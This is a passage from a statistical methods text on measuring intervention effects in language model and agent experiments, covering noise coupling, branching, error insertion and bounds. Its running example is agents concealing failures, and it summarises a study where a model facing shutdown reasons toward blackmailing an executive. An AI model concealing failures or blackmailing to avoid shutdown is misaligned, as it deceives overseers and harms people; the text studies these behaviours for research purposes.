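yₜ = argmax over v of (ℓₜ,ᵥ + gₜ,ᵥ), where gₜ,ᵥ = −ln(−ln uₜ,ᵥ)

and each u is a random number between 0 and 1. This picks tokens with exactly the probabilities the model assigns them. It also puts all the randomness into g, so once g is fixed, the prompt determines the whole text. A researcher can then replay a run under a changed prompt:

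1. Generate the control response and save the noise for each position.
2. Change the prompt.
3. At each position, let the model score the next token given the new prompt and the new text so far, add the saved noise for that position, and pick the highest total.
4. If the new response outlasts the old one, draw fresh noise for the extra positions.

Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save memory by storing the state of the random number generator at each position and recreating the noise from it. Their sampling method favours the original token. If a sampler picked "A" when "A" had probability 0.6 and "B" had 0.4, it will pick "A" again when the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3.

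When the original noise wasn't saved, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) draws new noise at random from the values that would have produced the observed text. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses recovered noise to write improved versions of student essays, and multiplies the noise by an adjustable factor to keep each new essay closer to the old one. An ablation should leave that factor at 1, since any other value changes the model's token probabilities.

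Setting the same seed in both arms is not always enough to keep their random numbers matched. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the problem in epidemic simulations, where one extra infection uses up random numbers and changes the ones every later event receives. The remedy is to tie each random number to a particular event. For a language model agent, a researcher could derive the noise from the item, the step and the token position, so that an extra tool call in one arm does not shift the random numbers used after it.

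Seeds should match across arms but differ across items. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, asked small models the same questions many times. When each answer had its own seed, Ali detected no tendency for answers to different questions to be right or wrong together in any of 12 sets of runs. When all the questions in one pass shared a seed, the tendency was strong, because a draw that favoured the letter "B" favoured it on every question whose answer letter came at the same position in the output. Sharing a seed did not change the distribution of answers to any single question, but an error bar that treated the questions as independent would have been wrong.

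### Where coupling helps and where it changes the answer

Coupling can make a comparison of averages much cheaper. Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show that for scores R₀ and R₁,

variance of the difference with independent noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × Cov(R₀, R₁),

where the covariance is the one under shared noise. If runs with the same noise tend to succeed or fail together, sharing it makes the estimate more precise. The average difference stays the same, because coupling changes only which outputs go together and not how often each arm produces them. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports the same condition for economic simulations.

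Comparing Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice computer science questions took 40% fewer samples with shared noise for the same error. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models. There was no reduction for very different models, because their scores were almost uncorrelated. An ablation that changes one line of a prompt seems likely to get the larger reductions, at least when responses are short. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) also skips scoring when coupled runs give identical responses, because the difference must be zero.

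A researcher estimating the joint rate can therefore share noise freely, but sharing noise can change measures that depend on pairs of outputs. Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, where each model gives either the response users prefer or a worse one.

| Model | Preferred response, prompt 1 | Preferred response, prompt 2 | Win rate, independent noise | Win rate, shared noise |
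|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Second | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Third | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

The first model ranks last with independent noise and first with shared noise, regardless of the number of samples. The researchers also saw a smaller change in ranking in real data, when they compared six Llama models on 500 user questions with GPT-4o as the judge. The 8-billion-parameter model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself under independent noise, but ranked first alone under shared noise.

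A user who asks two models the same question gets two independent draws, so the usual win rate correctly describes that user's experience. Benz and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that the usual rankings may be confounded by the randomness of generation. The usual win rate and the coupled one measure different things. So do two survivor effects calculated with different couplings, since the coupling also affects which runs fail in both arms.

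### A fact about the model or a convention

Suppose an agent's first word commits it to one of three approaches. "Edit" and "Test" always lead to failure on this task, and "Read" always leads to success. Under the old prompt, the agent picks "Edit" 60% of the time and "Read" 40%. Under the new one, it picks "Read" 60% and "Test" 40%. The failure rates are again 0.6 and 0.4.

Another standard sampler, inverse transform sampling, lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token on which a single random number lands. Here is how often a run fails in both arms under four couplings:

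| Coupling | Runs that fail in both arms |
|---|---|
| Independent seeds | 24% |
| Inverse transform, tokens in the order Edit, Read, Test | 0% |
| Inverse transform, tokens in the order Read, Edit, Test | 40% |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 32% |

Each arm's token probabilities are the same in every row. Changing only the order of the vocabulary moves the overlap from one end of its possible range to the other.

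Chatzi and colleagues compared Gumbel noise with inverse transform sampling on a real model. They took answers to 2,000 user questions, replaced a token in each and regenerated the rest with the original noise. Both samplers kept the new text closer to the original than fresh noise did, and Gumbel noise kept it closest.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version by assuming that a sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With more than two tokens, the noise must then be Gumbel to reproduce the model's probabilities. But language models don't have to be sampled this way. Ravfogel and colleagues take the assumption from a 1927 theory of human choice, describe this as an appeal to precedent, and acknowledge that other reasonable mechanisms would give different counterfactuals.

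According to *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), claims about how noise under one intervention relates to noise under another are untestable in principle, because nobody can observe both. With a language model, a researcher can observe both, but only after deciding how to match the noise under the two interventions. Anyone with the software can check whether a given seed leads to failure under both prompts, but the result depends on the sampler as well as the model. Switching to an equally accurate sampler can change the strata without changing the model's behavior in any way a user would see, so stratum membership is a convention when it is attributed to the model alone.

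The convention is most natural while the two texts remain the same, which may not be for long. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) uses the fact that no coupling can make two draws agree with probability greater than 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If two prompts give next-token distributions with a total variation distance of 1% at every position, matching tokens one at a time keeps at most 37% of pairs of runs identical for 100 tokens. For 1,000 tokens, a length agent runs often exceed, the share is less than one in 20,000.

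Once the texts diverge, the noise saved for position 500 applies to a word with a different role in a different sentence. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence, and replayed the noise. In both stories, the captain sailed the same ship to the same island, but Lyra lost everything there and Maeve found her lost love. Ravfogel and colleagues replayed noise after changing the model itself. Even with continuations of at most 25 tokens, switching from a base model to its instruction-trained version changed a person described as an Egyptian weightlifter to a squash player.

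*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes how replaying sampling noise can go wrong in a game. An agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the altered scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. The replayed noise favours "2" again, so a cautious choice becomes a reckless one. If the new scene has more options than the old, the extra options have no saved noise.

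Their solution carries over a meaning chosen by the researcher, such as caution, instead of the tokens. When they altered a model to write about women instead of men, the profession in a biography changed in 40% of cases with replayed noise and 4% with their method. This is useful when the profession should stay the same. In an ablation, the method would partly determine the result, because choosing failure as the meaning to carry over would itself increase the number of runs that fail in both arms.

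A paper that reports a survivor effect for sampled runs should therefore describe the coupling it used, and preferably give a second estimate from a different coupling. For long agent tasks, shared noise will probably give results close to those from independent seeds, except where an early decision shapes the rest of the run.

### Comparing failures item by item

A more practical approach avoids matching individual runs. For each item i, estimate the share of failures that the model conceals in each arm, q₀ᵢ and q₁ᵢ, and average the differences using the same item weights for both arms:

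standardised difference = Σ wᵢ (q₁ᵢ − q₀ᵢ), with weights that add up to 1.

Here is a sampled version of the earlier thousand-task example, in which the intervention again has no effect on how the model handles a failure:

| Tasks | Fail in control | Fail under intervention | Share of failures concealed, both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hard | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 500 moderate | 60% | 10% | 20% |

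If the researcher pools all the failures, concealment rises from 54% in the control arm to 73% under the intervention, because moderate tasks' share of failures falls from 43% to 11%. Fixed weights remove this selection between items. With equal weights for every task, concealment averages 50% in both arms.

The weights determine which items the result describes. With equal weights, it describes the average item. With weights proportional to p₀, it describes the failures that users of the old version see. Weights proportional to p₀ × p₁ give the survivor effect under independent seeds, since that product is the chance that two unrelated runs of the item both fail.

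A researcher who can run each item only once per arm can estimate that last version by using independent seeds and comparing concealment on the items that failed in both arms. The transition table from the previous section is therefore still useful when outputs are sampled, as a description of pairs of independent runs.

### Selection within an item

Fixed weights do not help if the intervention changes which runs of the same item fail. Suppose an agent begins a task by choosing at random between two routes, and the intervention does not affect the choice. Half the runs take a route that fails in both arms, and the agent conceals those failures. The other half take a route that fails only in the control arm, and the agent admits those failures.

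Suppose an agent attempts a single item by one of two routes, each taken in half of the runs, and conceals its failures only on the first. In the control arm both routes always fail, so the agent conceals half of its failures. Under the intervention only the first route fails, so it conceals all of them. Concealment among failures rises from 50% to 100%, although the intervention has not made the agent hide any failure it would have admitted. Comparing the arms item by item still shows this 50-point increase, because both figures come from the same item and there is nothing to reweight. The joint rate, meaning the share of all runs in which the agent fails and conceals the failure, is 50% in both arms.

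The survivor effect for this item is also 50 points with independent seeds, but it is zero if the coupling matches runs by route. Matching by route is better justified here because the agent chooses its route before the intervention makes any difference. Shared noise would match runs by route if the two texts stayed the same until the agent had chosen.

The standardised difference avoids this bias if, within each item and arm, the runs that would also fail in the other arm are as likely to involve concealment as the other failures. This assumption is principal ignorability applied to runs of one item. It is more believable than the same assumption across items, because difficulty no longer varies, but it can still fail through the two routes. Reading a sample of failures from each arm may reveal such routes.

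This bias can't be as large on items that nearly always fail. If an item fails 95% of the time in each arm, at least 90% of its paired runs fail in both, however the outcomes in the two arms are correlated. A researcher can repeat the comparison on such items, using separate runs to choose them, as in cross-fitting. If a large difference disappears on these items, it may have come from selection, although a real effect could also be weaker on them.

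### Dividing runs among items

For the joint rate, new items are usually worth more than repeated runs. With N items and R runs of each in both arms, the variance of the average difference is

(σ_b² + σ_w² / R) / N,

where σ_b² is the variance of the true differences between items and σ_w² is the variance from run to run within an item. If the total number of runs per arm is fixed, this is smallest when R is 1.

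That assumes new items cost nothing. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) allows for the cost of writing and checking them, which makes the best number of runs

R = √[(σ_w² / σ_b²) × (cost of an item / cost of a run)].

In the study's data on programming tasks, the ratio of the variances was 0.28. Repeating runs became worthwhile once adding a task took more resources than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per task were best when adding a task took as many resources as about 88 runs. These figures come from single models' scores. Comparing arms cancels much of the variation in difficulty, which lowers σ_b² and favours more repeats. A pilot with two or three runs per item can estimate both variances, which is impossible with only one run per item.

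The supply of items may also run out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and recommended using all the available questions before varying the wording of the prompt. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between covering tasks and repeating some of them, and uses disagreement between repeats to narrow the confidence interval. On a coding benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the intervals were typically 30.6% narrower than those from random sampling.

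The item-by-item comparison needs failures, and 20 runs of an item produce about 12 if it fails 60% of the time but about 3 if it fails 15% of the time. When the concealment rates are similar in both arms, the most efficient split gives each arm runs in proportion to 1/√p, where p is the item's failure rate in that arm. An item that fails 60% of the time in one arm and 15% in the other should therefore get twice as many runs in the second arm.

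*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling an item once its estimate is precise enough. In tests with 200 items, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%, and it samples more cautiously when success is rare. For a study of concealment, the researcher should set the precision target on the concealment rate. If the target is on the failure rate instead, the software may stop sampling an item that almost never fails before the researcher has seen a single failure.

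### Items with no failures in one arm

Many items will have no observed failures in one arm. The chance of this is (1 − p)ᴿ.

| Failure rate | No failures in 5 runs | No failures in 10 runs | No failures in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 55% |

If an arm has no failures on an item, recording 0% concealment would be a mistake, because it would make the arm look more honest just for failing less. Dropping the item from both arms is safer. Both averages then cover the same items, which avoids reintroducing selection between items, but they give more weight to items that both arms often fail. A researcher who drops items should report how many remain and what share of each arm's failures they cover.

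If the budget allows, the researcher can keep running an item until it has produced a set number of failures. This does not bias the concealment rate as long as stopping depends only on the number of failures, not on whether the model concealed them. The failure rate needs a correction because always stopping on a failure makes failures look slightly too common.

Some items, like the 300 repaired tasks in the first example, never fail under the intervention, so they have no concealment rate to estimate in that arm, however many runs are sampled. These items are hard to identify with certainty, because 30 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Items that never fail and items that fail too rarely to show a failure in the sample both still count towards the joint rate.

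## Fixing the starting point or the intermediate step by design

A researcher can still study tasks that never fail under the intervention by applying it only after the failure has happened. In the thousand-task example, 500 tasks fail under the old prompt. The researcher could save each of those runs at the moment of failure, then have the model write its report once with the confusing line still in the prompt and once without it. Both arms would then contain the same 500 failures.

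### Branching from a saved state

This design is called branching, and it has four steps:

1. Run the unmodified model to a point defined in advance, such as its first failed test.
2. Save everything that affects what happens next, including the conversation, the files and the number of steps left.
3. Continue from the saved state in each arm, including one that changes nothing.
4. Compare the arms over all the saved states.

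If B = 1 means that the unmodified model reached the branch point, the design estimates

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | B = 1],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes of continuing with and without the intervention. The arms share everything up to the branch point, so the intervention cannot affect B. (For the same reason, the isolation condition for separable effects holds automatically if the branch comes after the failure.)

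The rule for choosing the branch point must not depend on what happens later in the run. If an experiment branched at the step after which the original run never recovered, and reused that run as the control, the control would already be a known failure, so a new run that succeeded by chance would look like a repair. Reusing baseline failures causes the same bias.

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used branching to test ways of helping an agent that had received out-of-date information. The agent, Qwen3-14B, worked on household tasks in ALFWorld. About a quarter of the way through each task, the software showed it what it had seen two actions earlier instead of the current scene. Four actions later, the researchers split the run. In one branch, the agent carried on without help. In another, it looked around and saw the current scene, which the researchers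 call a full refresh. In a third, it also looked around, but the software hid the result.

The histories matched exactly up to the split on 65 tasks, which ended as follows:

| Without help | Both refreshes succeed | Only full refresh succeeds | Only hidden-result refresh succeeds | Neither succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 8 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 24 |
| Succeeds | 38 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 41 |

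The agent completed 41 tasks without help, 50 with a full refresh and 48 with the hidden result. Compared with no help, the gain was 13.85 percentage points with the full refresh (95% interval 4.62 to 23.08) and 10.77 points with the hidden result (1.54 to 20.00). The two refreshes differed by 3.08 points (−4.62 to 10.77).

The full refresh rescued ten tasks, and a refresh whose result the agent could not see rescued eight of the same tasks, so the new information was not necessary for those eight. Interrupting the agent does not seem to be enough by itself, because asking it to replan without looking raised success by only 1.49 points in a slightly larger set of 67 tasks. But the interval for the difference between the two refreshes is wide enough that seeing the scene could add ten points or nothing.

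Branching removes selection only up to the split. The agent failed 24 tasks without help and 15 with a full refresh, and 14 tasks failed in both branches, so the Jaccard index for the two sets of failures is 14/25, or 0.56. Because the sets differ, comparing how honestly the agent described its final failures in each branch would reintroduce selection bias. To avoid this, the split has to come after the failure and before the report.

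Filtering the tasks before the split can also limit which effects an experiment can show. In another test, Xiao and colleagues gave the agent correct information throughout and added an unnecessary refresh. They first tested 93 tasks that the agent had completed in an undisturbed run. Its outputs were deterministic, so the branch without a refresh repeated those successes, and the refresh could only do harm. It turned six successes into failures, a drop of 6.45 points. When they added the 13 tasks that the agent had failed, the refresh rescued two, and the drop shrank to 3.77 points, with an interval that includes zero. Testing a repair only on failed items creates the opposite bias, because it hides any harm the repair does to items that were already correct.

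A branch with no intervention is essential because agents often recover from errors on their own. Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs in *When to Intervene?* (2026). The agents fixed 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps.

Duan and colleagues also found that an agent that had recovered from one error fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. They interpret this as evidence that the first recovery helps with the next. However, their pairs of errors include only first errors that the agent fixed, so the same-type errors come from types it can handle. A branching experiment could test their explanation by saving the run at the second error and continuing it with and without the earlier recovery in the agent's history.

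Other researchers branch by changing one piece of information. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) replays a search agent's run from a chosen step after deleting one of the ten documents the agent had found. The paper attributes everything the agent then does differently to the missing document. This attribution is correct only if a replay with all ten documents would reproduce the original run, which researchers can check with a null test.

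Once the original and altered runs diverge, they may soon have little in common. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action a web agent had chosen at its first step and let the agent continue. One step later, the two runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, and the pages they had reached had a word overlap of 0.52. The difference in how often they named page elements that did not exist was −8.5 points at that step, −6.7 at the next and +12.1 at the one after. These figures compare behaviour on different pages, so they do not show the effect growing or reversing, and it is safer to use an outcome defined for the whole continuation.

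Branching covers only states the unmodified model reaches, and it cannot measure failures the intervention would have prevented. In the thousand-task example, branching at the moment of failure would correctly show that the confusing line has no effect on concealment, but it would not count the 300 failures that disappear when the line is absent from the start. If the intervention is a new stage of training, the retrained model also has to continue a history another model wrote.

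### Inserting and deleting error histories

An agent's earlier mistakes usually stay in its context, the text it reads before each new action. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) asked whether having those mistakes in the context makes later ones more likely. In ordinary ALFWorld runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions and 6.7% when failed actions made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks could cause both the failed actions and the low success rate, so this gap does not show whether the mistakes in the context have an effect of their own.

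The researchers therefore branched unfinished runs and inserted one, two or three failed actions with their error messages. None of these actions changed the simulated household, and the agent had the same number of actions left in each branch. In another branch, they inserted neutral exchanges of the same length. The table gives the percentage-point changes in success rate relative to continuing from the original history.

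| Exchanges inserted | Failures, a quarter of the way through | Neutral text, same point | Failures, halfway through | Neutral text, same point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Inserted failed actions lower performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text does. This difference does not clearly grow with the number of failures. With three insertions, neutral text produces about two thirds of the drop seen with failed actions. Without the neutral-text control, a researcher would have attributed the whole drop to the errors.

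Wang and colleagues also deleted failures already in the history. Removing the latest failure raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. Only runs with at least two failures can lose two, so the difference between these gains may partly reflect which runs were included. To compare the deletions, the researchers would need to remove one failure and two failures from the same runs. Deletion also shortens the text, and these tests did not include deleting a matching amount of neutral text.

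They ran three repeats of the tests made a quarter of the way through, using new random seeds. For one inserted failure, the average change was −4.6 points, with a 95% interval of ±0.9. All three repeats used the same tasks, so this interval measures how much the result varies between reruns but not how much it might change on new tasks.

The same paper makes a comparison that needs this kind of design. It introduces a training method that rewards agents for making fewer invalid actions. In ALFWorld, 15.8% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained an error after this training, compared with 18.3% after training on task success alone. Of the runs with errors, 52.4% succeeded with the new method and 21.0% without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method makes agents less likely to collapse after an error, but it may also have changed which runs contain errors. With the new method, runs containing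 an error succeeded more often than runs overall (52.4% compared with 41.2%), which is odd if errors still occur mainly on hard tasks. Starting both trained agents from the same saved errors would separate these explanations.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had earlier controlled the whole history. They asked models to keep a running total over many turns and replaced the models' previous answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, which shows the effect of length, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this further fall, so a result from one kind of model may not apply to another.

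These experiments set the intermediate step directly, so they estimate the effect of a given history whether or not the model would have produced it. The main risk is that artificial mistakes may not affect the model the way its own mistakes do.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models on worked solutions with inserted errors, each followed by an admission and a correction. On Sudoku puzzles, a trained Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of the natural errors made by a version trained without insertions. For a Gemma model doing multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%, even though the program that generated the inserted errors could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural ones.

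Training the models on inserted errors probably widened this gap. Selection may also contribute, because natural errors occur at steps that are hard for the model, while the program chose steps at random. Inserting errors at the steps where natural errors had occurred would help separate these causes. Even so, the result supports the earlier concern that staged failures could overstate a model's candour.

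Using recorded mistakes is a possible compromise. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives an agent part of an earlier run on the same task, taken from either a successful or a failed attempt, and reruns every tool call so the results match the current environment. The agent continues from text it could have written. But early steps from successful and failed runs can differ in many ways, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole opening, not of any single mistake in it.

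### Assigning the intermediate variable

Sometimes an intervention changes a measurable property of the response, such as its length, and the researcher wants to know whether that change explains another. This question arose when Han tested whether the Korean model volunteered required warnings to investors, for example that they could lose their money. Training the model to write in a plainer style cut its median response from at least 1,329 characters to 152, and cut the share of required warnings it gave by about 22 percentage points.

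Han first compared the models while statistically adjusting for the length of each response. The effect of the style training changed sign, so the training appeared to increase warnings. Han rejected this result because length is a post-treatment variable.

The sign can change. For example, suppose warnings depend only on question type and answer length, and style training makes every answer short.

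| Questions | Before style training | After style training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 about risky products | long answers, 50 with warnings | short answers, 10 with warnings |
| 100 simple ones | short answers, none with warnings | short answers, none with warnings |

Warnings fall from 25% to 5% of all answers, but among short answers they rise from 0 of 100 to 10 of 200, because the original model gives short answers only to simple questions. If the researcher asked both models for short answers to all 200 questions, each would give 10 warnings.

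Han then did this experiment with the real models, using a neutral instruction to ask each one for answers of about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The table gives the difference in warning rates between the style-trained and original models, in percentage points with 95% intervals. Han used two programs to detect warnings, one looser than the other.

| Requested length | Loose detector | Strict detector |
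|---|---|---|
| None | −22.3 (−26.6 to −17.9) | −21.8 (−26.4 to −17.3) |
| 100 characters | −2.0 (−4.1 to 0.2) | −1.0 (−2.7 to 0.7) |
| 200 characters | 0.7 (−1.6 to 2.9) | −0.3 (−2.3 to 1.6) |
| 400 characters | −5.1 (−7.8 to −2.5) | −3.3 (−5.3 to −1.3) |
| 800 characters | −5.3 (−8.4 to −2.2) | −4.4 (−7.0 to −2.0) |

The gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points at the longer lengths and was indistinguishable from zero at the shorter ones. Part of this change could come from the questions, since Han measured the original gap on 48 prompts and the others used an expanded set of 192. As with Han's data on investor warnings, nobody confirmed which model produced each response.

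Han analysed every answer by the length requested, even when the model missed the target. When asked for 800 characters, the original model wrote a median of 1,062, and a version trained to include the warnings wrote 620. Grouping answers by their actual length instead would bring back the problem in the invented example, because each model's answers would again affect which questions fell in each group. Analysing answers by requested length resembles intention-to-treat analysis in medicine, where researchers analyse patients by the treatment assigned to them, whether or not they took it.

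The drawback is that the analysis estimates the effect under a given instruction rather than at a given length. If the style-trained model also wrote less than the original when both were asked for 800 characters, length could still explain some of the remaining gap.

An instruction can also change more than its target. A model asked for 100 characters might leave out anything that sounds like a caveat. In another part of the study, Han shortened training examples by cutting off their endings, which also removed many questions and reduced the share of examples with a hedge from 51.5% to 23.5%. The models trained on these examples still wrote long answers, and the length of their output barely changed.

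Han concludes that assigned length is enough to reproduce most of the gap, but rightly does not claim that style training reduced warnings by shortening the answers. The experiment shows that the models behave similarly when given the same length instruction, but the training could have reduced warnings in another way that has a similar effect.

A researcher can also set the model's written reasoning. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) did this with a model that controls a robot and reasons in words before acting. The model succeeded in 97.3% of attempts with correct instructions and reasoning, but in only 11.5% with a corrupted instruction and reasoning that followed from it. When the researchers kept the corrupted instruction but supplied the correct reasoning, the model succeeded in 59.3% of attempts.

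Correct reasoning therefore recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost. The other 38.0 points are the effect of corrupting the instruction while keeping the reasoning correct. Some of that effect may come from the conflict between the two, which would rarely occur in normal use.

### Resampling within a chain of thought

Assigned text does not have to come from a person. A researcher can stop a model partway through its reasoning and let it write the rest many times. To measure the effect of sentence i, the researcher compares continuations that start just after it with continuations that start just before it:

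effect of sentence i = P(outcome | sentences 1 to i) − P(outcome | sentences 1 to i − 1).

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this approach in a scenario where a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They resampled 100 continuations per sentence to find which sentences in the reasoning lead the model to blackmail the executive.

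The basic score uses only continuations in which the replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. This is sound, although it resembles selection on a post-treatment variable, because once the earlier text is fixed, the sampler in effect assigns the next sentence at random.

Models often repeat an idea after a researcher removes it, so Macar and colleagues also computed a stricter score using only continuations in which the idea never returned. This score is harder to interpret. Suppose a model blackmails the executive in half its continuations, with or without a particular sentence about the affair, and always mentions the affair again before doing so. Removing the sentence has no effect on the blackmail rate, but the filtered rate falls from 50% to zero because the continuations that never mention the affair again contain no blackmail. It would fall even if the later mention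 did not cause the blackmail.

Macar and colleagues reduce this problem by resampling again from the point where an idea returns, instead of discarding the continuation. But the score still leaves out cases where the idea persists. This matters for their finding that sentences setting out a plan have a large effect, since reasoning that never returns to a blackmail plan is probably heading towards something other than blackmail.

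Their finding that statements about self-preservation have little effect is better supported. The researchers also inserted such statements, which does not require this filter, and the blackmail rate again hardly changed. They rightly say that self-preservation might still influence the model in ways it does not write down.

They also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubts, ethical concerns or alternatives. Some sentences were handwritten, some were borrowed from another model or another run, and some were resampled, meaning the model itself had produced them at that exact point. The model's reasoning continued as if nothing had been added after 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones. Handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed the blackmail rate on average, while resampled ones had much larger effects. Researchers who use only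 handwritten text could therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning has little influence. However, resampled sentences may also be more specific, and resampling cannot test an idea that the model would never express at that point.

In a further experiment, Macar and colleagues selected 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose one response that gave this answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, adding one more sentence each time, and sampled 100 endings at each length. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences, and they conclude that the hint biases the reasoning little by little.

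The design can show how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning, but choosing responses by their final answer makes the result harder to interpret. Reasoning that ends in answer B will usually favour B more strongly as it goes on, with or without a hint. Copying reasoning from unhinted runs that also ended in B would show how much of this increase to expect without a hint. Sampling hinted and unhinted reasoning at random, whatever the final answer, would avoid the selection.

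Resampling also takes a lot of compute. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) evaluated 30,000 reasoning steps from three starting points each, with 128 continuations per starting point, or 11.52 million in all. At that sample size, the difference between two rates near 50% still has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. To study how a model evaluates résumés, Macar and colleagues resampled once from each sentence in 500 responses per résumé and candidate name, then averaged over sentences with similar meanings. This requires fewer samples per sentence, but it gives the effect of a kind of sentence rather than the effect of one sentence in one response.

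The main differences between the four designs are:

| Design | Effect it identifies | Cost | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching from a saved state | Applying the intervention from that point on, in states the unmodified model reaches | One initial run per item, then at least one continuation per arm; software that can restore the environment | Misses failures that the intervention would prevent or cause earlier |
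| Inserting or deleting error histories | Having certain errors in the context, with the environment unchanged | The cost of branching, plus a neutral control of equal length | Inserted errors may not work like the model's own |
| Assigning the intermediate variable | The intervention's effect when both arms receive the same instruction or intermediate text | Every item in both arms at each setting | The assignment may change more than its target, or miss it |
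| Resampling within reasoning | Including a sentence, given the text before it | Often 100 or more continuations per sentence | Filtering continuations by what the model writes later |

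## Bounding the effect from separate arms

Readers of a published table usually cannot repeat the experiment. The table shows how many items were selected in each arm and how many of those had the feature, but not which items were selected in both. These totals are not enough to calculate the survivor effect, but they can limit it to a range given an assumption about how the intervention changes selection.

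Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification*, derived ranges of this kind for outcomes truncated by death. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a simpler version for wages, which economists observe only for people with jobs.

### Trimming the larger group

Suppose Han had published only totals for the Korean bias test. Before safety training, the model answered 1,620 questions and gave a stereotyped answer to 1,397 of them (86.2%). Afterwards it answered 575 and gave a stereotyped answer to 535 (93.0%). The range follows in four steps:

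1. Assume monotonicity, so that safety training adds no new answers. The model must then have answered all 575 of the later questions before training as well, so they are the always-selected group. Their stereotyped share after training is 93.0%.
2. The same 575 questions are somewhere among the earlier 1,620, and make up 575/1,620 = 35.5% of them. The totals do not show which ones they are.
3. Find the extremes. At most, all 575 had stereotyped answers before training, a share of 100%. At the other extreme, they include all 223 questions with counter-stereotyped answers, which leaves 352 stereotyped ones, or 61.2%.
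4. Subtract each extreme from 93.0%. The survivor effect is between −7.0 and +31.8 points.

The paired table gave −0.5 points, which is inside this range. A reader with only the totals could not tell whether safety training made the answers on those questions more or less stereotyped, but could reject a claim that it cut stereotyping on them by 10 points.

In general, let L be the share with the feature in the arm that selects more items, and q the smaller selection rate divided by the larger. In that arm, the always-selected items have a share between

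max(0, (L + q − 1) / q) and min(1, L / q).

If the intervention raises the selection rate, the researcher trims the intervention arm instead of the control arm.

The method also works for ratings. Suppose ten runs fail under the old prompt, and their explanations are rated 1 through 10 for clarity, with each rating used once. Four runs fail under the new prompt, with an average rating of 6. Under monotonicity, four of the ten old failures are always-selected. Their average rating under the old prompt was 8.5 if their explanations were the four clearest and 2.5 if they were the four least clear, so the survivor effect is between −2.5 and +3.5 points. Lee calls this trimming because it cuts off one end of the larger group's distribution.

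In *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"*, Imai (2008) proved that these ranges are sharp, meaning that no statistical method can narrow them without more data or another assumption.

The range is narrow when the two arms select at nearly the same rate, because there is little to trim. Lee's example is a randomised trial of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. Ninety weeks after assignment, about 54% of participants had no wage to observe, but the two groups' employment rates were so close that Lee could bound the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%.

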